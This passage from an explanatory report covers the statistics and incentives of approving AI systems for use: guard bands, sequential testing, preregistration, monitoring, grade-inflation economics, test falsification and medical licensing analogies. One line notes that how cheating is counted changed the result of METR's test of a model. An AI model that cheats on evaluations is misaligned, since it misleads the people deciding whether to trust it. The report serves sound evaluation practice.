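Reporting results separately for each scope can change the decision. Suppose the system summarises 307 of the hospital's 320 routine test records well, and 61 of its 80 complex ones. Its overall score is 92%, but it scores 96% on routine records and only 76% on complex ones. The hospital could let the system file summaries of routine records and keep full review for the rest. The hospital has to define "routine" before the test, because an evaluator who divides the tasks afterwards can often find a group in which the system did well by luck.

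Testing more scopes also raises the chance that a system passes at least one by luck. If a system falls just short of the standard in five unrelated scopes, and each test carries a 5% risk of false approval, the chance of at least one false approval is 23%. The hospital can keep the overall risk at 5% by testing the scopes in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

Developers are also less likely to have trained on a hospital's private records than on a public benchmark. Governments have begun to use private tests for the same reason. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that organisations can submit their own datasets to NIST and see how leading models perform on them, under rules that forbid using the data for training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale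 AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Scale AI kept the questions private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

A hospital that sends its test tasks to a developer's servers needs a contract that bars the developer from training on them. The hospital should also replace some tasks in each round of testing and keep the others. If the system does worse on the new tasks, either it had learned the old ones or the new ones are harder. Doctors can rate the tasks' difficulty to help tell which.

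### A guard band for 400 tasks

Suppose the standard is 90% and the system scores 92% on 400 tasks. The standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08/400) = 1.36 percentage points

The hospital wants to limit the risk of approving a system that falls just short to about 5%. It therefore subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which is the distance that cuts off 5% of a normal distribution on one side:

92% − 1.645 × 1.36 = 89.8%

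This lower bound is below 90%, so the hospital does not approve the system. The system passed 368 tasks and needed 369. If it had scored 92% on 500 tasks, the standard error would have been 1.21 points and the lower bound just over 90%, so the hospital would have approved it. The guard band, the margin between the standard and the score required, is therefore about 2.2 points for 400 tasks and 2 points for 500.

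The normal approximation is slightly lenient for pass rates this close to 100%. An exact calculation would require 371 passes out of 400, or more than 600 tasks at a score of 92%. The hospital should choose its method before the test, because the method can change the decision when the result is this close to the threshold.

A guard band reduces false approvals but causes more false refusals. A system with a true pass rate of 92% has slightly less than an even chance of passing at least 369 of 400 tasks. Giving it an 80% chance of approval would take about 1,300 tasks, but a system with a true rate of 95% would need only about 180. The International Network recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of tasks. NIST's report AI 800-3 proposes statistical models that can often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

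#### When false refusals cost more

The 5% limit makes sense only if a false approval is much worse than a false refusal. Let A be the cost of a false approval, R the cost of a false refusal, and π the probability that the system's true rate is below the standard. Approving the system has an expected cost of πA and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − π)R, so the hospital should approve when

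π < R/(A + R)

If the hospital knows nothing else about the system, the scores it should require on 400 tasks are:

| Cost of a false approval, relative to a false refusal | Highest acceptable π | Score required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times as high | 5% | 92.2% |
| 4 times as high | 20% | 91.2% |
| Equal | 50% | 90.0% |
| One-third as high | 75% | 88.9% |

For the system that scored 92%, π is about 7%, so the hospital should approve it unless a false approval would do more than about 13 times as much harm as a false refusal. The required score in the last row is below the standard, which could suit a clinic where patients would otherwise get no help and staff can easily withdraw the system.

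The hospital should avoid counting the same harm twice. The 90% standard already reflects the harm from bad summaries. If that harm simply adds up from case to case, the hospital gets the best average result by approving any system whose estimated true rate is above 90%, with no guard band. A guard band makes sense when a false approval has other bad effects, such as a contract that is hard to leave or a loss of patients' trust.

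### Stopping a test early

An evaluator can often reach a decision before running every planned task. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator checks after each task whether the results favour one conclusion strongly enough to stop.

Suppose the hospital wants at most about a 5% chance of approving a system with a true rate of 90%, and at least an 80% chance of approving one with a true rate of 95%. A pass is 0.95/0.90 times as likely from the better system, and a failure is 0.05/0.10 times as likely. Taking logarithms lets the evaluator add up the evidence:

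- Each pass adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054.
- Each failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693.
- The hospital approves the system if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77.
- It refuses the system if the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56.

The sequential test approves a system immediately if it passes its first 52 tasks and rejects one that fails three of the first 12. It needs about 125 tasks on average if the true pass rate is 95%, and about 75 if it is 90%. A fixed test with the same aims needs about 180. Using fewer tasks helps when a doctor has to grade each summary.

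A sequential test can sometimes run longer than the fixed one, so the hospital should set a maximum length. The tasks also have to come in random order. The evaluator can't run an ordinary test and stop the first time the lower bound passes 90%, because each extra check gives a weak system another chance to pass by luck.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A written rule keeps the evaluator from adjusting the standard to suit the result. The International Network calls for preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model. The hospital's rule should specify the harness, the required score, and how to count refusals, failed connections and cheating. Counting cheating differently can by itself change the result greatly, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

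Evaluators usually need to tune prompts and settings before a model performs well. The International Network warns that tuning and scoring on the same tasks is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 400 tasks, the hospital would have only 80 to 120 for the final score. On 100 tasks, it would have to require a score of about 94% to be confident that the true rate is at least 90%. The Network also notes that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning, so the hospital could tune on 100 tasks and keep 300 for the final score.

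The rule should also limit retests. A system that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The hospital could allow a retest only after the developer has made a documented change, and use new tasks for it.

### Whether to keep the person in the loop

Under full review, the hospital should compare the combined work of doctor and system with that of the doctor alone and the system alone. Once the combined workflow is running, the hospital sees only the combined results. To learn how an alternative would have done, it has to have the task redone that way, for example by paying another doctor to summarise the same record without the system.

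Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, a September preprint, propose a way to spend a fixed replay budget. The evaluator first runs all three arrangements on a small pilot set. The pilot shows roughly how far the workflow leads each alternative, and on which tasks the alternatives' results are hard to predict. Every later task then gets one probability of a replay by the human alone and another of a replay by the agent alone. Each probability is

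q = √(λs/(ηcd²))

Here, s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the gap between the workflow's estimated lead and the lead required. The evaluator sets λ to favour whichever comparison is harder to settle, and η to keep spending within the budget. If a replay costs four times as much, its probability falls by half. A minimum probability gives every task some chance of being replayed.

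The evaluator then draws the replays at random and estimates the workflow's lead on each task as

T − m − (Y − m)/q if there is a replay, and T − m if there is not

where T is the workflow's result, m is the predicted result of the alternative and Y is its actual result. Suppose the workflow succeeds, the pilot predicts a 70% chance that the agent alone would succeed, and q is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimate is 0.3. With one, it is −1.2 if the agent succeeds and 3.8 if it fails. If agents actually succeed on half of such tasks, these estimates average 0.5, which is the correct lead even though the prediction was wrong.

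The organisation keeps the workflow only if the lower bounds on its leads over both alternatives are high enough. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with enough independent tasks, the risk of wrongly declaring that the workflow beats both is at most 5%. A bad pilot makes the estimates noisier but does not raise this risk.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the new method correctly declared the workflow better in 77.1% of runs. A standard method that considers only unpredictability and cost did so in 65.1% of runs with the same budget. If the harder comparison alone limits the result, the standard method would need about 38% more tasks to match the new one. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method did worse, reaching the correct conclusion in 39.1% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the standard method. The budget excludes the pilot, which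 could use up the savings in a small evaluation.

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of X-rays and skin images in six settings. On average, clinicians with AI help judged the cases better than clinicians alone in every setting, but worse than the AI model alone. A hospital that compared the workflow only with unaided clinicians would have missed that the model did better by itself. These results come from studies of image reading, so they don't show that a hospital could safely remove its doctors. In a coding benchmark, people working with an agent did better than either alone. They solved 31.11% of tasks, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone.

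### Shadow use and wider scope

In shadow use, the system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The hospital's system could summarise each day's records while doctors write their own summaries without seeing the system's. Other doctors would then grade both without knowing which ones the system wrote. Shadow use exposes the system to current file formats, missing data and slow connections without putting patients at risk.

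Shadow use does not show how doctors will behave once they have the summaries, and some may stop reading the records. It also can't fully test some systems, such as an agent that books appointments, because each step the agent takes depends on the clinic's reply to the previous one.

After shadow use, the hospital can widen the scope in stages, starting with full review. Utah's agreement with Doctronic ties each step only to a number of patients, but the hospital could also require a lower bound above the standard and a limit on dangerous omissions. Capping the number of unchecked summaries in each stage would limit the harm if the decision was wrong.

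Monitoring then shows whether performance holds up. Suppose doctors review 100 summaries a month and the hospital returns to full review if they find 15 or more bad ones. If the true success rate stays at 92%, about one month in 70 will produce a false alarm. If it drops to 80%, the hospital has a 92% chance of noticing in the first month. But if it drops only to 88%, the chance is about 22% a month, so the decline could easily go unnoticed for several months. Adding up results over several months would help detect such small declines.

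### When a result expires

The approval applies to the system the hospital tested. The hospital should reconsider it if the model version, the harness or the mix of patients changes. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting it and all settings. Hosts can change how they run a model in ways that are hard to detect from average scores, so the hospital could rerun a few tasks every week.

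After an update, the hospital can give both versions the same 400 tasks. Suppose the new version fails 20 tasks that the old one passed, and passes 12 that the old one failed. The net loss is 8 tasks, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √32/400, or 1.4 points. This does not prove that the update made the system worse, but the true loss could be more than 4 points. If the old version had only just met the standard, the hospital should return to full review until it has done more testing.

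Results can also become outdated while the system stays the same. Gilda and Gilda propose that every score carry an expiry date and a statement of the tasks and languages it covers. According to research they cite, fixed public tests are useful for 6 to 12 months before contamination makes the scores meaningless. An expired result would count as uncertain rather than disproved. They acknowledge that developers could game the dates by rerunning old tests without meaningful changes. Requiring some new tasks at each renewal would make this harder.

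### Where official guidance stops

The International Network's advice covers much of this design, including the purpose of the test, the number of tasks and preregistration. But it excludes how to interpret results, so a hospital can't use it to decide what score would justify which use. It also excludes how to build new tests and mostly excludes agents, which need the most care when a deployer grants autonomy.

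The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document released as a first draft in January 2026. The draft also covers analysis and reporting, and Smith notes that it recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. Princeton University urged NIST to go further and link reliability thresholds to deployment decisions. It points out that before entering service, an aviation system must meet targets that depend on the consequences of failure.

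NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) comes closer to designing the test around the decision. Its four-stage method builds an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation states those objectives before deciding what to measure. The article also warns that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". NIST's report AI 800-4 reviews current practices for post-deployment monitoring and their problems.

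### Slower release and the cost of testing

Extra testing delays the benefits of a good system. In the earlier cost example, keeping an unnecessary review on a system with a true success rate of 94% loses 0.068 per task, while dropping the review on one with a true rate of 88% loses 0.364. Suppose the deployer could keep the review for another 3,000 tasks to find out which system it has. Waiting loses 204 if the system is good and saves 1,092 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the system is bad is above 16%. This assumes that the deployer would otherwise have taken 3,000 tasks to notice the problem.

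Small organisations may not be able to afford hundreds of tasks graded by experts. The International Network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritise. A small clinic could keep full review, which makes a weaker system acceptable and so requires less evidence, or it could share a test with other clinics.

Fixed rules can also produce bad decisions when something unexpected happens, such as the discovery that 30 tasks have wrong answers. The hospital can have someone who hasn't seen the scores correct the tasks, then report the results with and without the correction.

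### Tests that become targets

When a test decides who gets approved, developers have a reason to work on whatever the test rewards. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) assumes developers will respond this way and examines how much weight a public benchmark should give each item.

In the simplest case, with one item, let w be the social value of a one-point improvement, x how easily effort improves the item, s the variance of its score and r the developer's aversion to risk. If the benchmark gives the item a weight of v, the developer puts in enough effort to improve it by vx. The benefit to society, after subtracting the cost of the effort and the burden of risk, is

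wvx − v²x/2 − rsv²/2

This is highest when

v = wx/(x + rs)

For example, if w and r are 1 and x is 4, an item with a variance of 1 should get a weight of 0.8, and one with a variance of 4 should get 0.5. Noise lowers the weight because a cautious developer invests less when real progress may not show up in its score. With many items, the formula also accounts for training that improves several of them at once.

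Haupt and colleagues applied this model to established question sets. They estimated social value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. Few test items involved work that the workers wanted AI to improve, and for every mathematics item, some other item served their preferences better. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the items, while pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%. A plain average may therefore steer developers towards abilities that they can improve with example answers.

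These findings depend on whose preferences are counted. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out consumers, students and the risk of accidents, and the estimates of cost and noise come from small research models. The formula is meant to steer developers, so a hospital should not use it to decide whether a system is fit for use. It gives dangerous omissions less weight if they are hard to fix, even though they harm patients just as much.

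## Grade inflation and the incentives of those who issue scores

Developers work on whatever a test rewards, and the people who set and mark tests also respond to incentives. Economists have studied this most closely in schools, where the people who award grades often benefit when grades are high.

### Why schools inflate grades

In *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (2005), Chan, Li and Suen explain how grade inflation can arise even when employers expect it. In their model, a school has good and mediocre students, and the mix varies from year to year. The school knows which students are good. Employers see how many As it awards but can't tell whether a year with many As had many good students or easy marking. They pay each graduate what they expect someone with that grade to be worth.

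Suppose a school has 100 students. One year in three is strong, with 60 good students, and the other years are weak, with 30. A good student is worth 100 to an employer and a mediocre one 60. The school can award either 60 As or 30. If it awards 60 As in a weak year, 30 mediocre students get an A.

Honest grading is not stable, because if employers trusted the school to grade honestly, they would pay 100 to anyone with an A. The school could then award 60 As in a weak year and raise the pay of 30 mediocre students from 60 to 100 without lowering the pay of the good ones.

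Inflating in every weak year is not stable in this example either. Employers would learn that an A from a year with 60 As is worth 86.7 on average, so each good student in a weak year would be paid 13.3 less. Chan and colleagues assume that the school cares more about its good students, whose later success brings it donations and prestige. If it gives their pay three times the weight, their loss counts as 3 × 30 × 13.3, or about 1,200. The mediocre students gain 30 × 26.7, or about 800, so the school would do better to grade honestly.

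In equilibrium, the school inflates in just enough weak years for the loss and the gain to balance:

probability of inflating in a weak year = π/(1 − π) × F/U × 1/(R − 1)

Here π is the share of strong years, F and U are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and R is the weight on good students' pay. If the result is 1 or more, the school inflates in every weak year. In the example it is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5, or one-half. Half of the years with 60 As are truly strong, and an A from a year with 60 As is worth 90. When the school inflates, its 30 good students lose 10 each, which counts as 900 after weighting by R, and 30 mediocre students gain 30 each, for a total of 900.

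Mediocre students benefit from this and good students lose. The school ends up worse off than if employers could see each student's ability. In weak years it does no better than it would with honest grades, and in strong years its 60 good students earn 90 instead of 100. Promising to grade honestly wouldn't help, because employers have no way to check. The formula also implies that a school with more strong years will inflate more often, because its claim to have an excellent class is easier to believe.

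Employers in the model lose nothing, because they pay the right amount on average. But an employer who needs to know which graduate can do a difficult job would lose, as would a hospital choosing an AI system.

Inflating a signal can help in other settings. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (2026) models firms that make worse promotion decisions because a new job title reveals a worker's ability to other employers. When firms give impressive titles more freely, titles reveal less, so firms have less reason to distort who does which job. The overall benefit can disappear if workers need the prospect of promotion to motivate them, or if many workers change employers.

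### How inflation spreads and what might stop it

One school's inflation can make it easier for another to inflate if their strong and weak years tend to coincide. Suppose strong and weak years are equally common, two schools have the same kind of year 80% of the time, and the first school inflates its grades in half of its weak years. In the years it inflates, employers will on average put the chance that its class is strong at 44% if the second school grades honestly. If the second school also inflates in half of its weak years, that average rises to 58%, because employers more often see many As at both schools and take this as a sign of a strong year. The first school then has a reason to inflate more. If the schools' years are unrelated, inflation at one doesn't make it easier for the other to inflate.

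The Daily Economy's *Inflated Grades Deflate Future Earnings* recommends that schools print the class average next to each student's grade. Chan and colleagues doubt that this would stop grade inflation, because it persists in their model even though employers already know the share of As. A school could instead commit to a fixed number of As, which outsiders can count. But in the example, a limit of 30 As would leave the school slightly worse off than inflation does, because half of its good students would get Bs in strong years.

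In the example, the risk of being caught reduces grade inflation more. If the school loses an average of 20 per inflated grade, through lower pay for its students or damage to its reputation, it inflates in only one-sixth of weak years, and at an average loss of 40 it never inflates.

Publishing information may achieve little if nobody acts on it. *Degrading the Grade* (2026) reports that NC State University publishes its grade distributions, yet instructors there still differ greatly in how leniently they grade. It blames the administration for not using the figures to evaluate instructors, and proposes penalizing those whose grades stray from their department's average.

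### What inflated grades do to students

Average grades in American high schools have risen by 0.48 points since the mid-1980s, according to Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* (2026). In *Easy A's, Less Pay* (2026), Denning, Nesbit and colleagues measured the effect on students using high-school records from Los Angeles and Maryland, linked to data on later education and earnings. They estimated how much each teacher inflated grades on average and, separately, how readily each teacher gave a passing grade. Both measures are distinct from how much a teacher improves students' learning. In a 2025 draft, Denning and colleagues reported that the measures passed the bias tests usual in research on teachers' effects.

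Students whose teachers had higher average grade inflation later had lower test scores, were less likely to finish high school or go to college, and earned less. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher whose average inflation is one standard deviation higher reduces the present value of their students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. The Daily Economy puts this at about $10,000 per student for a class of about 21.

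Easy A's may lead students to study less, but leniency at the pass mark had a different effect. Fewer students had to repeat a year and more finished high school, though the long-run effects were limited.

In Sweden, Nordin, Heckley and Gerdtham (2019) found that students from schools with lenient grading went on to earn more, largely because their grades got them into better universities and better-paid fields. *Assessments in Education* (Sievertsen, 2022), a review of economic research, cites another Swedish study that found more grade inflation in areas where schools faced more competition.

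The American and Swedish results can both be true, because inflated grades may reduce what students learn but still help them win places that would otherwise have gone to other students.

### How employers read inflated grades

Chan and colleagues assume that employers interpret grades correctly. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested this in an online experiment. They gave 200 students and recent graduates a mathematics test and selected 18 of them as job candidates. They then asked 926 people to act as hiring managers and randomly assigned each to one of three grading schemes:

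- nine grades, from C− to A+;
- three grades, from B− to B+;
- three grades, from A− to A+.

The managers knew that all three schemes applied to the same candidates and that each spread them roughly equally across its grades, so a B+ in the second scheme meant the same as an A+ in the third. When asked where the boundaries between grades lay, managers in the two three-grade groups gave nearly identical answers.

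Even so, managers estimated that candidates with As had scored 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher on the test than candidates with the equivalent Bs. Managers also set pay on the scale of the SAT, a college admissions test whose mathematics section runs from 200 to 800, and earned more when their offers were close to a candidate's actual SAT score. Their offers to candidates with As averaged about 12 to 14 points more than under either of the other schemes.

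Using fewer grades also made the offers less accurate. The average error was 22% of the average offer under the nine-grade scheme and rose by about 1.5 percentage points under either three-grade scheme. Managers also relied more on their prior beliefs. Each extra point in the gap a manager expected between men's and women's scores changed the gap in offers by 0.32 points under the nine-grade scheme and by 0.64 points when all the grades were As.

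The experiment is good evidence that knowing about inflation does not always lead people to correct for it. But the stakes were small, and only about half of the participants had hiring experience. Managers also saw little besides a grade and the candidate's gender, whereas a real employer usually has a CV and an interview.

For AI, the result suggests that a test on which most models score above 90% could make them look better than an equally informative test on which they score around 60%. If the leading models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, buyers may also rely on each developer's reputation instead.

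### When pass-fail grades reveal more

A scale with fewer grades can convey as much information as a finer one, or more. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies optional certificates for sellers. A seller with a middling product may not want an exact score but may be willing to apply for a certificate that shows only a "pass".

In the simplest example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each seller earns what buyers expect the product to be worth. Suppose certification costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers with a quality of at least 0.8 apply. A seller at 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with a certificate and also 0.4 without one, because uncertified products range from 0 to 0.8 and average 0.4. Buyers learn only that the other 80% of products are below 0.8.

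If the certifier instead passes everything above 0.5, certified products are worth 0.75 on average and the others 0.25. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the cost, so the whole top half applies. Under an "honours" scheme, the certifier gives a plain pass from 0.4 to 0.8 and exact scores above that. The table shows the average squared error in buyers' estimates, so lower is better:

| Scheme | Sellers who apply at a cost of 0.4 | Error at a cost of 0.4 | Error at a cost of 0.2 |
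|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| Pass-fail | Top 50% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Honours | Top 60% | 0.011 | 0.001 |

When certification is cheap, most sellers apply even if the grades are detailed, so pass-fail grading discards information. When participation is compulsory, coarse grades aren't needed to attract applicants at all. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five compulsory labels did.

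The model assumes that sellers know their own quality, that the certifier measures it perfectly and wants to inform buyers, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a product has no certificate. Pass-fail grading could help a voluntary AI certification scheme if developers would otherwise not take part. But a hospital that needs a system with 95% accuracy learns little from a certificate that requires 80%. A regulator that can compel testing has less reason to withhold the exact score.

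### How far the comparison with schools holds for AI

Laufer, Levy and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* (2023) that grade inflation can seem to benefit both the university and its students. They explain what is wrong with it by treating the evaluator as a party with its own interests, which may differ from what society wants the evaluation to achieve. AI evaluation has the same problem when a developer and a benchmark's owner both benefit from impressive results.

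Buyers of AI are in much the same position as employers reading school grades. A buyer who sees a high score often can't tell whether the model is strong or the test was easy, and many scores are close to the maximum. If leading models tend to improve at the same time, one developer's inflated score could also make a rival's more believable, as can happen with grades from two schools.

A developer that grades its own product has less reason for restraint than a school. In the model of grade inflation, a school holds back because inflation harms its good students, whose As lose value. A developer reporting on one model has no such group to protect, although inflated scores may make buyers doubt its later claims. An independent organisation that scores many developers' models is more like the school, because its approval loses value if it gives every model high marks.

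However, outsiders can rerun many AI tests, whereas an employer can't make a graduate sit last year's exams again. This makes inflated scores more likely to be caught, and a higher chance of being caught sharply reduced inflation in the school example. But outsiders must be able to use both the model and the test under the same conditions, which they often can't do if the benchmark is private or the developer has not released the model.

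The main harm that Denning and colleagues found does not apply directly to AI evaluations. A student may work less after an easy A, but a high score has no such effect on a trained model, so their estimate of lost earnings is no guide to the harm from inflated AI scores. The developer is more like the student, since it may stop improving an ability once its model has the top score. A lenient pass mark can let a struggling student go on learning, but it lets an unfit AI system start doing work badly.

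### Tests that candidates can falsify

Schools inflate grades after the exam, but a candidate can also manipulate what goes into a test. Some carmakers fitted devices that reduced emissions only during official testing. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test for a regulator that expects manipulation. In their model, the candidate always wants approval, knows how the test works and loses more the further it moves its result from the truth.

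The regulator's best response is to require a higher score than it needs. Suppose approval is worth 1 to a developer, each percentage point of score inflation costs the developer 0.1, and the regulator wants to approve systems with a true score of at least 80%. If the regulator requires 90%, a developer whose system is truly at 79% would have to spend 1.1 to reach it, which is more than approval is worth. A developer whose system is truly at 85% would spend 0.5 and pass. The higher requirement therefore keeps out every system below 80% while still allowing all the others to gain approval.

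Under this solution, some developers of fit systems must also inflate their scores to pass. A system with a true score of 85% would fail if its developer reported that score. The extra 10 points allow for deliberate manipulation, unlike the guard band described earlier, which allows for chance error.

If inflating scores costs less, the regulator can't keep out every unfit system. At 0.04 per point, with approval worth 1, a developer could add up to 25 points without a loss, so even a required score of 100% would not stop a system at 79%. Inflating its score to 100% would cost 0.84, for a net gain of 0.16. The regulator can remove the incentive to inflate by approving a random 16% of systems that report 79%. The developer then does equally well without inflating, and the regulator approves far fewer unfit systems than if they all inflated. If falsification costs nothing and can't be detected,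 the test provides no useful information.

A regulator that can detect manipulation can discount a result in proportion to the manipulation it finds. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this works best with more than two possible results, because the regulator can then lower a candidate's grade step by step. Pass-fail grading may therefore attract more candidates but be less suitable where manipulation is the main worry.

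The model assumes that the regulator knows how hard falsification is and commits to its rule in advance. AI regulators rarely know this, and the difficulty probably differs between developers. A strict standard set for developers who can easily inflate scores would exclude good systems from developers who can't. When a high score triggers restrictions, a developer may want a low score, so the same reasoning would favour setting the threshold lower than the regulator otherwise would.

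### Who pays for a good benchmark

Buyers and regulators benefit from a sound benchmark whether or not they helped pay for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private organisations will therefore spend too little on making benchmarks valid. In their model, an organisation invests until the cost of further work exceeds the benefit to itself.

Suppose the first unit of work on a benchmark is worth 100 to society and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The first unit costs nothing, and each further unit costs 1 more than the one before. Society gains from the first 50 units, but a benchmark maker that receives only a fifth of the value will stop after about 17.

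Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to grow because, as models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few experts can write such questions. They cite data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium these experts earned over their main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that difficult evaluation work is expensive, but not that organisations invest too little in it. That conclusion depends on the assumption that benchmark makers receive only part of the value they create. Costs may rise more slowly if evaluators use unsolved mathematical problems, because nobody has to know the answers in advance.

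A developer may fund a benchmark to gain influence over it. In an extension of the model, companies work to shift a test towards tasks that suit their own products, and they work harder when more depends on the score. They can do this by influencing which tasks are included, without changing any grades. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend that benchmark makers keep current questions secret but publish how they choose and check them, under the control of an independent, publicly funded body.

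### A simulated market for evaluations

Keeping questions secret may help some benchmarks more than others. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 customer groups, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and the press. Over 40 months, developers decided how to spend their budgets and customers chose between products. In the main runs, AI models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors. The researchers compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what it tested.

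Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The simulation assumes that a private test weights abilities somewhat differently from its public version. Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. It would score 60.5 on a public medical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. It would score 65 on a private version that weights them equally, although it would be no better at medicine.

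This consistent pattern disappeared when private tests kept the same weights as the public ones, so it depends on the assumption that the weights differ, which the researchers did not check against real benchmarks. They also chose the six abilities in the model and how much each group of customers values them. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. An evaluator that wants to keep its test private can check for this problem by comparing the same models' scores for each ability on the public and private versions.

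Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that charges developers for each submission, publishes their best result and sells early access to new tests. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly in both runs where AI models made the decisions. These runs also suggested the market would become less concentrated, but 30 runs with fixed decision rules suggested the opposite. With so few runs and no clear effect in either version, the simulation can't show how an evaluator's fees would change the market.

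## Professional licensing and independent audit as models for AI approval

Doctors, like AI systems, take tests that cover only a small part of the work they will later do. Medical licensing therefore combines exams with supervised practice, limits on the work a doctor may do and the threat of losing a licence. There are several recent proposals to approve AI systems in a similar way.

### How a profession limits scope

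Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the American system for clinicians. A candidate completes an accredited degree, passes national board examinations and trains under supervision. Her scope of practice defines which services she may provide, to which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital also decides which procedures she may perform there. It reviews her results and can suspend these permissions, called privileges, if it has safety concerns.

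A physician must continue her education, and must take periodic assessments to keep her board certification. State medical boards investigate complaints and can fine her, require retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence.

A surgeon can hold a full licence and still not be allowed to perform a particular operation at a particular hospital. The licensing exam keeps out candidates who know too little to start practising, and later evidence determines how much they may do alone.

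#### Setting a pass mark by judgement

Many licensing bodies set the pass mark with the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff. Expert judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate her chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of the average estimates is the pass mark. For example, three judges might rate four questions about prescriptions:

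| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Common drug interaction | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rare drug interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Overdue blood test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **2.5** | **3.2** | **2.9** |

The pass mark is 2.9 out of 4, or 72.5%. The second judge alone would have set it at 62.5% and the third at 80%. Because the judges disagree this much, the pass mark has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and halving that error would take 12 judges. This uncertainty adds to the chance error in the candidate's own score.

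The method is harder to apply to AI because the judges have a human candidate in mind. A person who scores 72.5% has probably answered most of the easy questions correctly, but a model could get the same score while recognising rare drug interactions and making mistakes with standard doses. This is another reason to set a separate minimum for each essential skill.

#### Do licensing exams predict performance?

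Licensing scores predict later performance, but not strongly. Norcini and colleagues (2014) linked the licensing scores of doctors who had trained outside the United States to about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. If 10% of patients died under a doctor with an average score, about 9.6% would die under a doctor with the higher score.

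Exams can also predict other aspects of a doctor's work. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec and found that those who scored lower on communication in a clinical skills exam later drew more complaints to regulators.

These studies include only doctors who passed, so they probably understate the relationship between exam scores and results in practice. They also can't fully separate a doctor's skill from the quality of her hospital. Even so, they compare scores with results directly, and such comparisons are mostly missing for AI. In the Oxford trial described earlier, models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well members of the public did when using the models.

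### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explores an approach inspired by how clinicians qualify. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

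Clinicians are a relevant comparison because generative AI accepts almost any input. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the FDA's observation that clinicians "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter".

#### Two measures of risk

The FDA would first rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

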